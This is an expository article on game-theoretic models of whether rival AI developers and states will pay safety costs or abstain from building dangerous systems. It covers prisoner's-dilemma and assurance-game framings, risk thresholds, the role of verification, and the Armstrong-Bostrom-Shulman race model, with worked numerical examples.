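# Game-theoretic models of whether rival AI developers can agree to pay safety costs

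## The safety cost as a game between rivals

Companies and governments that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide how much safety work to do. This work takes staff, computing power and months of testing, so a developer that does it may finish behind a rival that does not. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Since 2013, researchers have used it to study when rival developers will do safety work, and whether they would keep a promise to do it once they had a good opportunity to break it.

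### The safety tax

What a developer gives up for safety is usually called the safety tax or alignment tax, where alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term in a 2019 talk and posted the slides in *AI alignment landscape* (paulfchristiano, 2019), where Rohin Shah described it in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety". Besides money, the tax includes developer time, extra computing power and lost performance, according to *Alignment Tax*, an Alignment Forum entry by markovial and Dakara. The entry also describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning the system removes all of its performance, so a developer either deploys an unaligned system or does not deploy one at all.

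OpenAI's pause in 2026 was a tax of this kind. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the company found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. During such a pause, a rival can release a better model and win over customers and researchers.

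Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) quantify the safety tax in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, a developer's safety level is s = A·X^α·p^(−θ), where X is the computing power it devotes to safety, p is the performance of its system, and A and α describe how productive safety work is. The exponent θ measures the tax. For a fixed X, a 1 per cent rise in performance lowers safety by about θ per cent. If θ is zero or negative, there is no tax. This may roughly describe self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both capable and safe.

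Christiano distinguished between getting developers to pay the alignment tax and doing research to reduce it. Game theory is mostly relevant to whether developers are willing to pay.

### Four payoffs, four games

Take two developers. Each must either pay the safety tax or skip it, and neither knows the other's decision when it makes its own. Four payoffs, with conventional letters, describe the situation from either side:

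- T (temptation) goes to a developer that skips while its rival pays.
- R (reward) goes to each developer when both pay.
- P (punishment) goes to each developer when both skip.
- S (the sucker's payoff) goes to a developer that pays while its rival skips.

| Developer's own payoff | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | R | S |
| Developer skips | T | P |

A best reply is the choice that earns a player most, given what the other player does. Each column of the table holds the two payoffs to compare, R and T if the rival pays, and S and P if the rival skips. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Whether the two would gain from both paying is a separate question, which depends on how R compares with P.

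| Game | Ordering | Best reply if the rival pays | Best reply if the rival skips | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Skip | Skip | Both skip |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R > T > P > S | Pay | Skip | Both pay, or both skip |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Skip | Skip | Both skip |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Pay | Pay | Both pay |

(Assurance and harmony games allow slightly different orderings too, as long as the best replies stay the same and both players prefer mutual payment to mutual skipping.)

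The prisoner's dilemma is the best known of these games. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a game with its payoffs a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They wanted to know whether people who cannot make binding agreements would learn to play the equilibrium. Skipping the safety cost is better for a developer whatever its rival does, so a developer that knows only its own payoffs will skip it, and no reassurance about the rival's intentions changes that. In a deadlock, both developers also skip the cost, but neither has reason to regret it, because both prefer the outcome in which nobody pays to the one in which both pay.

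In an assurance game, a developer wants to pay the safety cost if it is confident that its rival will pay, and to skip it if it expects the rival to skip. The outcome therefore depends on whether each developer can reassure the other that it will pay.

The type of game therefore affects whether an agreement can be self-enforcing. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it without outside punishment, given that the others keep it. In the two-by-two game, an agreement to pay is self-enforcing when mutual payment is a Nash equilibrium. On 29 September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026) observes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties. Promises without penalties can hold in an assurance game, but in a single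 round of a prisoner's dilemma they cannot hold unless something first changes the payoffs.

It is hard to tell from developers' behavior whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. In both games, a developer's best reply to a rival that skips the safety cost is to skip it too. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to allow for relaxing its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, which fits either game. The games differ only in what a developer does when it is sure the rival is paying.

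### A running example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates for real developers. Two equally capable developers race for a prize worth 1. If both pay the safety tax, or both skip it, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one skips it, that developer is f times as likely to win as the other, where f is the speed factor. With f = 1.5, the developer that skips wins with probability 1.5/(1 + 1.5) = 0.6, and the one that pays wins with probability 0.4. A winner that paid the tax causes no disaster, but a winner that skipped it causes one with probability d. A disaster leaves both developers with 0, and the loser of the race gets 0 in any case.

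A lone skipper therefore earns T = 0.6 × (1 − d), and two skippers earn P = 0.5 × (1 − d) each. R stays at 0.5 and S at 0.4 for any d, because a payer that wins always wins safely. In the tables that follow, the first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

With d = 0.05:

| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.57 |
| A skips | 0.57, 0.40 | 0.475, 0.475 |

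This is a prisoner's dilemma. Skipping the safety cost raises a developer's payoff from 0.50 to 0.57 if its rival pays, and from 0.40 to 0.475 if its rival skips. Both therefore skip, and each ends up 0.025 worse off than if both had paid.

With d = 0.18:

| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.492 |
| A skips | 0.492, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.41 |

Now the temptation is slightly smaller than the reward, so the game is an assurance game. An agreement to pay would be self-enforcing, but only narrowly, since paying earns a developer just 0.008 more than skipping when its rival pays. If A thinks B will pay with probability q, paying earns A 0.40 + 0.10q and skipping earns 0.41 + 0.082q, so A pays only if q is at least about 0.56. A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to keep its promise will therefore skip, even though both developers prefer the outcome in which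 both pay.

With d = 0.30:

| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40, 0.42 |
| A skips | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.35, 0.35 |

At this level of risk, each developer does best by paying the safety cost whatever its rival does, so the developers do not need an agreement. If the rival skips the cost, a developer that pays has a 40 per cent chance of a safe win. Skipping it too would raise the chance of winning to 50 per cent, but three in ten of those wins would be worth nothing, which leaves a 35 per cent chance of a win that has any value.

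Bruns (2015), in *Names for Games*, describes a kind of periodic table of two-by-two games, in which swapping payoffs turns one game into its neighbour. The example moves through part of that table as d rises. First R overtakes T, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and then S overtakes P, which turns that game into harmony.

In a deadlock, both players do better if both skip safety than if both pay for it. The example cannot produce one, because two skippers split the same prize as two payers and also bear a risk. A deadlock requires skipping to bring some gain of its own even when everyone does it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race with such a gain. The payoffs in each round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so each round is a deadlock. Over the whole race, though, two players who always choose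 safety expect 59 each, while two who never do expect 68 × (1 − p) each, where p is the greatest risk a player can accumulate. Once p passes about 13 per cent, mutual safety is the better outcome and the players face a social dilemma.

The example resembles one version of the model by Jensen and colleagues, in which each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance (a formula of this kind is called a contest function) and only the winner can cause a disaster. Their developers also bear an extra cost when disaster strikes, which the example leaves out. The ratio of 1.5 also appears in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), where an unsafe company advances 1.5 steps a round and a safe one 1.0. There, the unsafe company is certain to finish first because it gains half a step every round, whereas in the example it only has better odds.

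Two of the example's assumptions are questionable. One is that losing to a safe rival is exactly as bad as a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calls this attitude enmity and lets it vary from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, the value assumed here. The other is that developers count only their own losses, so the 0.025 that each developer loses in the first table excludes harm to people outside the race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes the same simplification for its firms, and notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms gave some weight to the wider losses.

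### Paying the tax or not building at all

In the running example, which is the tax game, everyone builds, and the safe choice is to pay the safety cost and go slower. Much of the public argument is about whether to build a dangerous system at all. In this abstention game, the safe choice is not to build. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the possible outcomes. If neither side builds, there is no race or prize, and nothing changes. If only one side builds, it is sure to win, provided it keeps control of its system. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

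The two games can lead to opposite choices at the same level of risk. On the running example's scale, winning the abstention game is worth 1 and losing or disaster is worth 0, with the status quo set halfway between at 0.5. (The post likewise assumes that winning is as good as losing is bad.) If a builder's system ends in disaster with probability 0.30, then T is 0.70, R is 0.50, P is 0.35 and S is 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In the tax game at d = 0.30, paying was always best. R and P are the same in both games, which differ only in what happens to a developer that plays safe alone. It still wins four times in ten if it pays a tax, but abstaining takes it out of the race. Abstaining is in effect the maximum tax on markovial and Dakara's scale, equivalent to giving the rival an infinitely large speed factor.

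The post reaches a more hopeful conclusion than this arithmetic because it treats disaster as far worse than defeat. That assumption can turn the abstention game into an assurance game at quite modest levels of risk.

People disagree over labels partly because they are describing different situations. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models in strategic scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the pessimistic label in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Katzke and Futerman (2025), writing about states that race to build superintelligence, call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game.

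Other writers ask about one game and answer with another. *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, asks why AI companies do not commit to refrain from what they consider dangerous. It answers by describing companies that either slow down or speed up, with speeding up as the dominant strategy, meaning the best reply to whatever rivals do. That may be right about slowing down, but it does not follow for refraining, where the payoffs and stakes are different.

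### Where the models come from

Economists had developed most of the tools before anyone applied them to AI. The patent-race models of Loury in 1979 and of Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980 related the structure of a market to how fast its firms pursue an invention. Starting in 1983, models by Fudenberg and colleagues, and then by Harris and Vickers, let firms respond to each other's progress, so that a firm that fell behind might overtake the leader or give up. Fudenberg and Koh write that their own model differs from these older ones because it includes the risk that one firm's research ruins its competitors along with itself.

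In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues added the possibility of disaster to models of the race, in a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Teams in their model can improve their chances of winning by skimping on precautions. From 2019, The Anh Han and co-workers used evolutionary models instead, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population of developers, who do not calculate equilibria. Jensen and colleagues, who studied the price of computing power, credit this line of work with examining how safety affects both the speed of development and the risk, and when government taxes or subsidies would help.

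More economists took up the subject in 2026. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, publicised the paper on 22 June. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and other heads of American AI firms backed him. By Fudenberg and Koh's account, over 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations on 15 September, gave competing incentives as a reason a slowdown might not happen. Fudenberg and Koh's paper,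 dated 24 September, starts from Amodei's proposal and examines when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. Gan's paper followed in November and tries to separate the effect of the prize from that of each laboratory's neglect of the risk it imposes on the others.

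## The risk of disaster at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game

A side that abstains from building a dangerous system gives up the chance to win with it but avoids the risk of causing a disaster. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* works out the level of risk at which the abstention game changes from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

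### Deriving the threshold

Let the status quo be worth 0, and let a side that builds first and keeps control of its system take W from its rival. A disaster costs each side D, and happens with probability p if anyone builds. This probability is the same for two builders as for one, because the post assumes that only the first system matters: a controlled one can block any dangerous successor, and nobody can stop an uncontrolled one. The four payoffs are then:

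- T = (1 − p)W − pD for a side that builds alone.
- R = 0 for each side if both abstain.
- P = −pD for each side if both build, because the even chances of gaining and losing W cancel out.
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD for a side that abstains while its rival builds.

Mutual abstention is stable if neither side gains by building alone, so R has to be at least as large as T. This requires pD ≥ (1 − p)W, which rearranges to

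p ≥ W/(W + D).

At every risk between 0 and 1, R is above P and P is above S, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and an assurance game above it. (The 13 per cent line in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* marks something else, the point at which R overtakes P.)

Take W = 1 and D = 9, so that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is then 1/10, or 10 per cent. At p = 0.05 the game is a dilemma:

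| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −1.40, 0.50 |
| A builds | 0.50, −1.40 | −0.45, −0.45 |

At p = 0.20 it is an assurance game:

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1.0 |
| A builds | −1.0, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

In the second table, a side that builds alone expects to lose 1.0, even though it is certain to win the race if its system stays under control.

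The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to W. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. How bad it is to lose the race does not affect the threshold, because neither T nor R includes that payoff.

P stays above S because the model assumes that only the first system matters. The post's author notes in a reply to a comment that if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, abstaining may become the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose a second builder's system ruins everyone with probability r even when the first one is safe. A side facing a rival that builds will then abstain once r exceeds W/D, about 11 per cent with these numbers.

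### How sure each side must be

Above the threshold, abstaining is best only for a side that is confident enough that its rival will abstain too. Call this confidence q. Building improves a side's prospects by (1 − p)W whatever the rival does. If the rival abstains, a controlled system turns 0 into W, and if the rival builds, joining in turns a sure defeat into an even race. Building adds the expected cost pD only if the rival abstains, because a rival that builds creates the same risk anyway. A side should therefore abstain if q × pD ≥ (1 − p)W, or

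q ≥ (1 − p)W/(pD).

With W = 1 and D = 9:

| Probability of disaster | Confidence needed that the rival abstains |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

Verification therefore still matters in an assurance game, because it raises q, A's confidence that B will abstain, without changing the payoffs. Suppose p is 0.20 and A gives B a 40 per cent chance of abstaining, so A would build. Before A has to choose, an inspection that catches half of all secret projects and never raises a false alarm finds nothing at B's sites. A's confidence rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5), or 57 per cent, and A abstains. At p = 0.15, the same inspection result would not be enough to make A abstain.

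Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue on these grounds that verification can be far from perfect. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. A state therefore does better to hold back if it is only a little over 11 per cent sure that its rival will too. They also think that a project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human abilities) would be hard to hide because it would need enormous data centres.

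In another, less encouraging example from their paper, the United States believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders regard domination by China as no better than extinction, they will build, even though they are 80 per cent confident that China would hold back. They would have to be 90 per cent confident to hold back themselves.

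Fear of losing doesn't change the threshold, but it does raise how sure each side must be that the other will abstain. In the earlier example, with W = 1, D = 9 and p = 0.20, increasing the loss from defeat from 1 to 9 leaves mutual abstention stable but raises the required confidence from 44 to 80 per cent. Some officials may see defeat as that bad. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who draw a comparison with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to fall behind.

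### When the rivals disagree about the risk

So far both sides have agreed on p. Suppose instead that A believes the risk is 5 per cent and B believes it is 20 per cent, again with W = 1 and D = 9. Each side calculates its payoffs from its own estimate:

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 0, 0 | −1.40, −1.0 |
| A builds | 0.50, −2.6 | −0.45, −1.8 |

A builds regardless of what B does. B would like both to abstain, but if A builds, B does better by building too, with a payoff of −1.8 rather than −2.6. Racing is therefore the only equilibrium, even if B is right about the risk. Making B more worried would not change the outcome, but raising A's estimate of the risk above 10 per cent would make an agreement possible.

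An agreement to abstain is stable only if every party's estimate of the risk is above that party's own threshold, so it depends on the least worried party. Rivals may also disagree about how much safety costs, but in the abstention game only their views of p, W and D matter.

Doubt about a rival's beliefs can have the same effect as a real disagreement. Suppose A also puts the risk of disaster at 20 per cent, but B thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A is unworried. B can then be at most 40 per cent sure that A will abstain. B builds, because it would need to be 44 per cent sure to abstain itself.

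*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company that underestimates the risk sees less harm in exploiting the restraint of others. More cautious companies then expect it to show less restraint and to do more harm if it gets ahead. The first of the paper's four strategies for improving cooperation is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that developers can safely ignore safety and security risks.

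The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk of AI takeover at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman has called it "not zero" and Demis Hassabis "probably non-negligible". It concludes that, given the lab leaders' own views, an agreement with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms. If D is nine times W, this follows for somebody who puts the risk at 10 per cent or more, but may not for somebody who will only say that it is not zero. Governments have to be worried enough too. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

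### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty on superintelligence would be unstable. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes his reasons: being months behind could mean being left behind for good, and a party could break out of an agreement too easily. He blames "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead. An incentive to break out while the rival complies makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, but fear that the rival will break out can also wreck an agreement in an assurance game, where better monitoring would help.

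The commentator Hunter Ash, whom the post also quotes, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and it refrains from firing because the other side would retaliate. In the view he is arguing against, building a superintelligence is the same act as firing it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". I think the contrast is right about the model, but the conclusion is not.

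In the abstention game, the danger from its own system can deter a developer from building, but retaliation cannot. The probability of disaster must be above 50 per cent to deter the developer only if it would lose no more from disaster than it would gain from winning.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. Aligning a system slows the growth of its capability, so a country that pauses for safety loses security if its rival does not. They conclude that both countries will cut alignment to the lowest workable level.

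This security formula has no term for disaster. Catalini and colleagues justify the emphasis on relative capability by saying that strategic defeat is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a future one. But without a term for disaster, no level of risk could turn the game into an assurance game, so we cannot use the model to determine whether the real race is one.

On its own, the formula also gives a dilemma only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose capability grows by 1.0 under careful development and 1.5 under racing. With ψ = 2, two careful countries get −1.0 each and two racing countries get −1.5 each, so both would prefer mutual care. With ψ = 0.5, two careful countries get 0.5 each and two racing countries get 0.75 each, so both would prefer mutual racing and the game is a deadlock.

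*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which countries race because leading is better than following, even though each expects to lose by racing. According to the paper, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. In the abstention game at p = 0.20, both sides may likewise build and lose 1.8 each, because a side that abstained alone would lose 2.6. In that game, however, a pause can work without changing the payoffs if each side trusts the other to keep it.

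The main result of the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues is that countries tend to speed up when the advantage of moving first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable, so the report is less one-sided than its title suggests. In the model, both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so the disagreement between A and B above cannot arise.

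### The case for an assurance game

The post credits Katja Grace, who led a large survey of AI researchers, with arguing several times over the years against treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Time's *ai is not arms race* (2023) compares it to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. Anyone who runs is also in danger, which can push T below R. The essay adds that researchers and investors who chase fame and fortune may care much more than the public about whether Meta beats Microsoft. In the model, such people have a larger W, so it takes a higher risk to make them abstain.

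Askell and colleagues set out more general conditions for cooperation. By cooperating they mean developing AI responsibly at some cost in time and money, so their subject is closer to the tax game, but their condition applies to any two-by-two game. It is rational to cooperate if

qR + (1 − q)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

Five things make this easier to satisfy:

- Each company is more confident that the other will cooperate (a higher q).
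- Mutual cooperation is worth more (a higher R).
- Cooperating alone costs less (a higher S).
- Exploiting a cooperative rival brings less (a lower T).
- Mutual defection is worse (a lower P).

A higher risk of disaster has mixed effects on the incentive to abstain. When p rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in the abstention game, T falls by 1.5 and P by 1.35, and both changes favour abstaining. But S falls by 1.2, which makes abstaining alone worse.

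Askell and colleagues leave open whether the AI race will be a collective action problem at all, and they do not claim that it is an assurance game. Their analysis assumes that the first company to develop a system gains at least a moderate advantage. They argue that an assurance game is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma because any change that solves the dilemma would also solve the assurance game, but not vice versa. For example, fines and legal liability lower T and P, and customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S.

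If one company visibly comes to trust another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some ways trust can break down. A company may underinvest in safety unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences, or an agreement may be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company is keeping it.

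### A model of a moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Critics replied that each state would still have an incentive to keep developing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines this reply using a model of two states. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the institute, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

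Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins causes a catastrophe with probability 15 per cent, while one that pauses and wins causes none. The paper bases the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, and warns that such surveys are very uncertain. Four other quantities vary:

- Δ is the frontrunner's lead in capability, with 0 for equal states.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. When it is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory.
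- w is the winner's advantage (the paper writes W). A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − w.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on the same scale. It can be greater than 1.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ, so a state that pauses can still win. The paper is about a moratorium, but its formulas amount to a tax game in which the speed factor is e^B. This factor is about 4.5 when σ is 0.1 and about 2.1 when σ is 0.2.

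Let v be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state that expects its rival to pause will pause too if

C ≥ (w/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × v − 1.

A state that expects its rival to race will pause anyway if

C ≥ (0.85w/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × v − 1.

For two equal states, v is 0.5, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (w) | Uncertainty (σ) | Mutual pausing is stable from C = | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from C = |
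|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues call the region below the first threshold "preemption", the region between the two thresholds "trust", and the region above the second "safe harmony". A smaller advantage for the winner and greater uncertainty both make pausing easier to sustain. When the states are unequal, there is also a "subversion" region, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it. With w = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

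The model is consistent with the abstention game. If a state that paused had no chance of beating one that raced, the first threshold for equal states with w = 1 would be about 2.3, and the second would disappear. The first threshold would then be the same as the post's, expressed on a different scale. On the post's scale, mutual abstention at p = 0.15 is stable once D is at least 5.7 times W.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states may be moving towards the region where a moratorium is in their interest, because people increasingly perceive the cost of losing control as high. They point to open letters by researchers, opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes governments have set up since 2023. This is indirect evidence about C, which in the model is the cost as the state itself sees it. They also assume that both states have the same C, and leave differing beliefs to future work. If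 beliefs differ, a rise in average concern may achieve little while one capable state remains unworried.

### How much winning is worth

A commenter on the post objects that W could be as large as D, or larger, because a winner might be able to use the resources of much of the universe to pursue its own values. Building superintelligence quickly could also let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If W equals D, mutual abstention is stable only if the risk of disaster is at least 50 per cent.

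The commenter doubts that real decision-makers reason about the universe this way, but takes the point about long life more seriously. The post's author replies that most government decision-makers are not considering life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be. The commenter expects them to start considering it at about the time they start taking extinction seriously.

Unlike military dominance, long life might also benefit the loser of the race. Suppose that any controlled superintelligence brings both sides a benefit of 8, on top of the 1 that the winner takes from the loser, and that disaster still costs 9. The threshold for stable abstention rises to 50 per cent. But below about 47 per cent, both sides prefer mutual building to mutual abstention, so the game is a deadlock and neither side wants an agreement. A temporary pause is easier to defend against this objection than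 a permanent ban because it postpones the benefit instead of giving it up, but a leader who expects to die during the pause would still expect to miss the benefit.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson raise the opposite objection, that the race may have no decisive prize, because competition in AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks quickly to rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the related point in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that losing is much less frightening if the winner cannot dominate everyone else, because the others may catch up. In the abstention game, a smaller prize lowers the threshold, and a less frightening defeat lowers the confidence each side needs.

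One reply is that an AI system able to improve itself might turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this, because returns to research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would limit the pace of improvement, but they accept that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Katzke and Futerman's argument suggests a second reply. They say that a system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's military would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. A less powerful system may therefore offer a smaller prize and threaten a smaller disaster. If W and D shrink in proportion, the threshold does not change.

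Governments also base their decisions on the prize they expect to win, whether or not it exists. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that talk of a race can help create one, because each country reads the other's investment as a sign of hostile intent and invests more in response.

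## The first race model: how much safety each team chooses

The thresholds in the abstention game come from a choice between two actions with a fixed risk of disaster. Real developers can take more or less care, which changes the risk. Armstrong and colleagues included this in their 2013 model, in which each team chooses its level of safety and the winner's level determines the probability of disaster. The journal *AI and Society* published the model in 2016, and Abraham and colleagues call it a foundational framework for studying AI races.

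### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and µ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and the teams' capabilities are independent. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI system. That system works with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

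A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is enmity, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If the winner's safety level is s, its expected payoff is therefore s and each loser's is (1 − e)s. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's safe win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's win.

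The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Going from no safety to full safety lowers a team's score by one point, while two teams' capabilities can differ by up to µ points. If µ is 0.2, a team that skips every precaution beats any rival that takes them all. If µ is 5, two teams differ in capability by about 1.7 points on average, so the stronger one can usually take every precaution and still win. If full safety slowed teams half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ.

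Even in a fierce race, teams in this model take some precautions. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if precautions had no benefit for the team taking them, no team would take any, with or without competitors. In this model, disaster is certain if the winner has taken no precautions, so winning that way is worth nothing. Each team therefore prefers to take some precautions, even though they lower its chance of winning.

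### No team knows any capability

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. Organisations knew their staff and resources, but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it.

Since all teams face the same problem, we look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. We then consider what happens if one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε.

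1. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. The cut has the same effect as moving the team's whole range of possible capabilities up by ε. The team loses a slice at the bottom of the range, where it would almost certainly have lost, and gains a slice at the top, where it is sure to win. That slice has probability ε/µ however many rivals there are.
2. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − (1 − e)s, or se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/µ.
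3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its system is now less safe by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.
4. The team has no reason to change its safety in either direction when se/µ = 1/n.

Solving the last equation gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ is at least en. The probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if every team chooses full safety.

With e = 1 and µ = 1.5, two teams each choose a safety level s of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.30, and the risk is 70 per cent. The gain from lowering safety is the same function of s in both races, but a team with four rivals expects to win only one time in five, so its own carelessness is much less likely to turn a win into a disaster.

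### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability, x, can match its safety to it. More capable teams still win in equilibrium, so a team's chance of winning is the chance that all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which is (x/µ)^(n−1). Balancing the gain from a small cut against its cost gives

e(n − 1)s = x(1 − s′),

where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The factor 1 − s′ is there because stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety. This bunches the scores together, so a small cut overtakes more rivals. The solution is a straight line:

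s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

or 1 if x is at least en − e + 1.

Weak teams take the most risk. They seldom win, so they seldom suffer the consequences of their own carelessness, and a small cut in safety raises their chance of winning by a larger proportion than it would for a strong team.

The risk of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, is

1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1))

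when µ is below en − e + 1, and

(en − e + 1)^n/((n + 1)µ^n)

when it is not.

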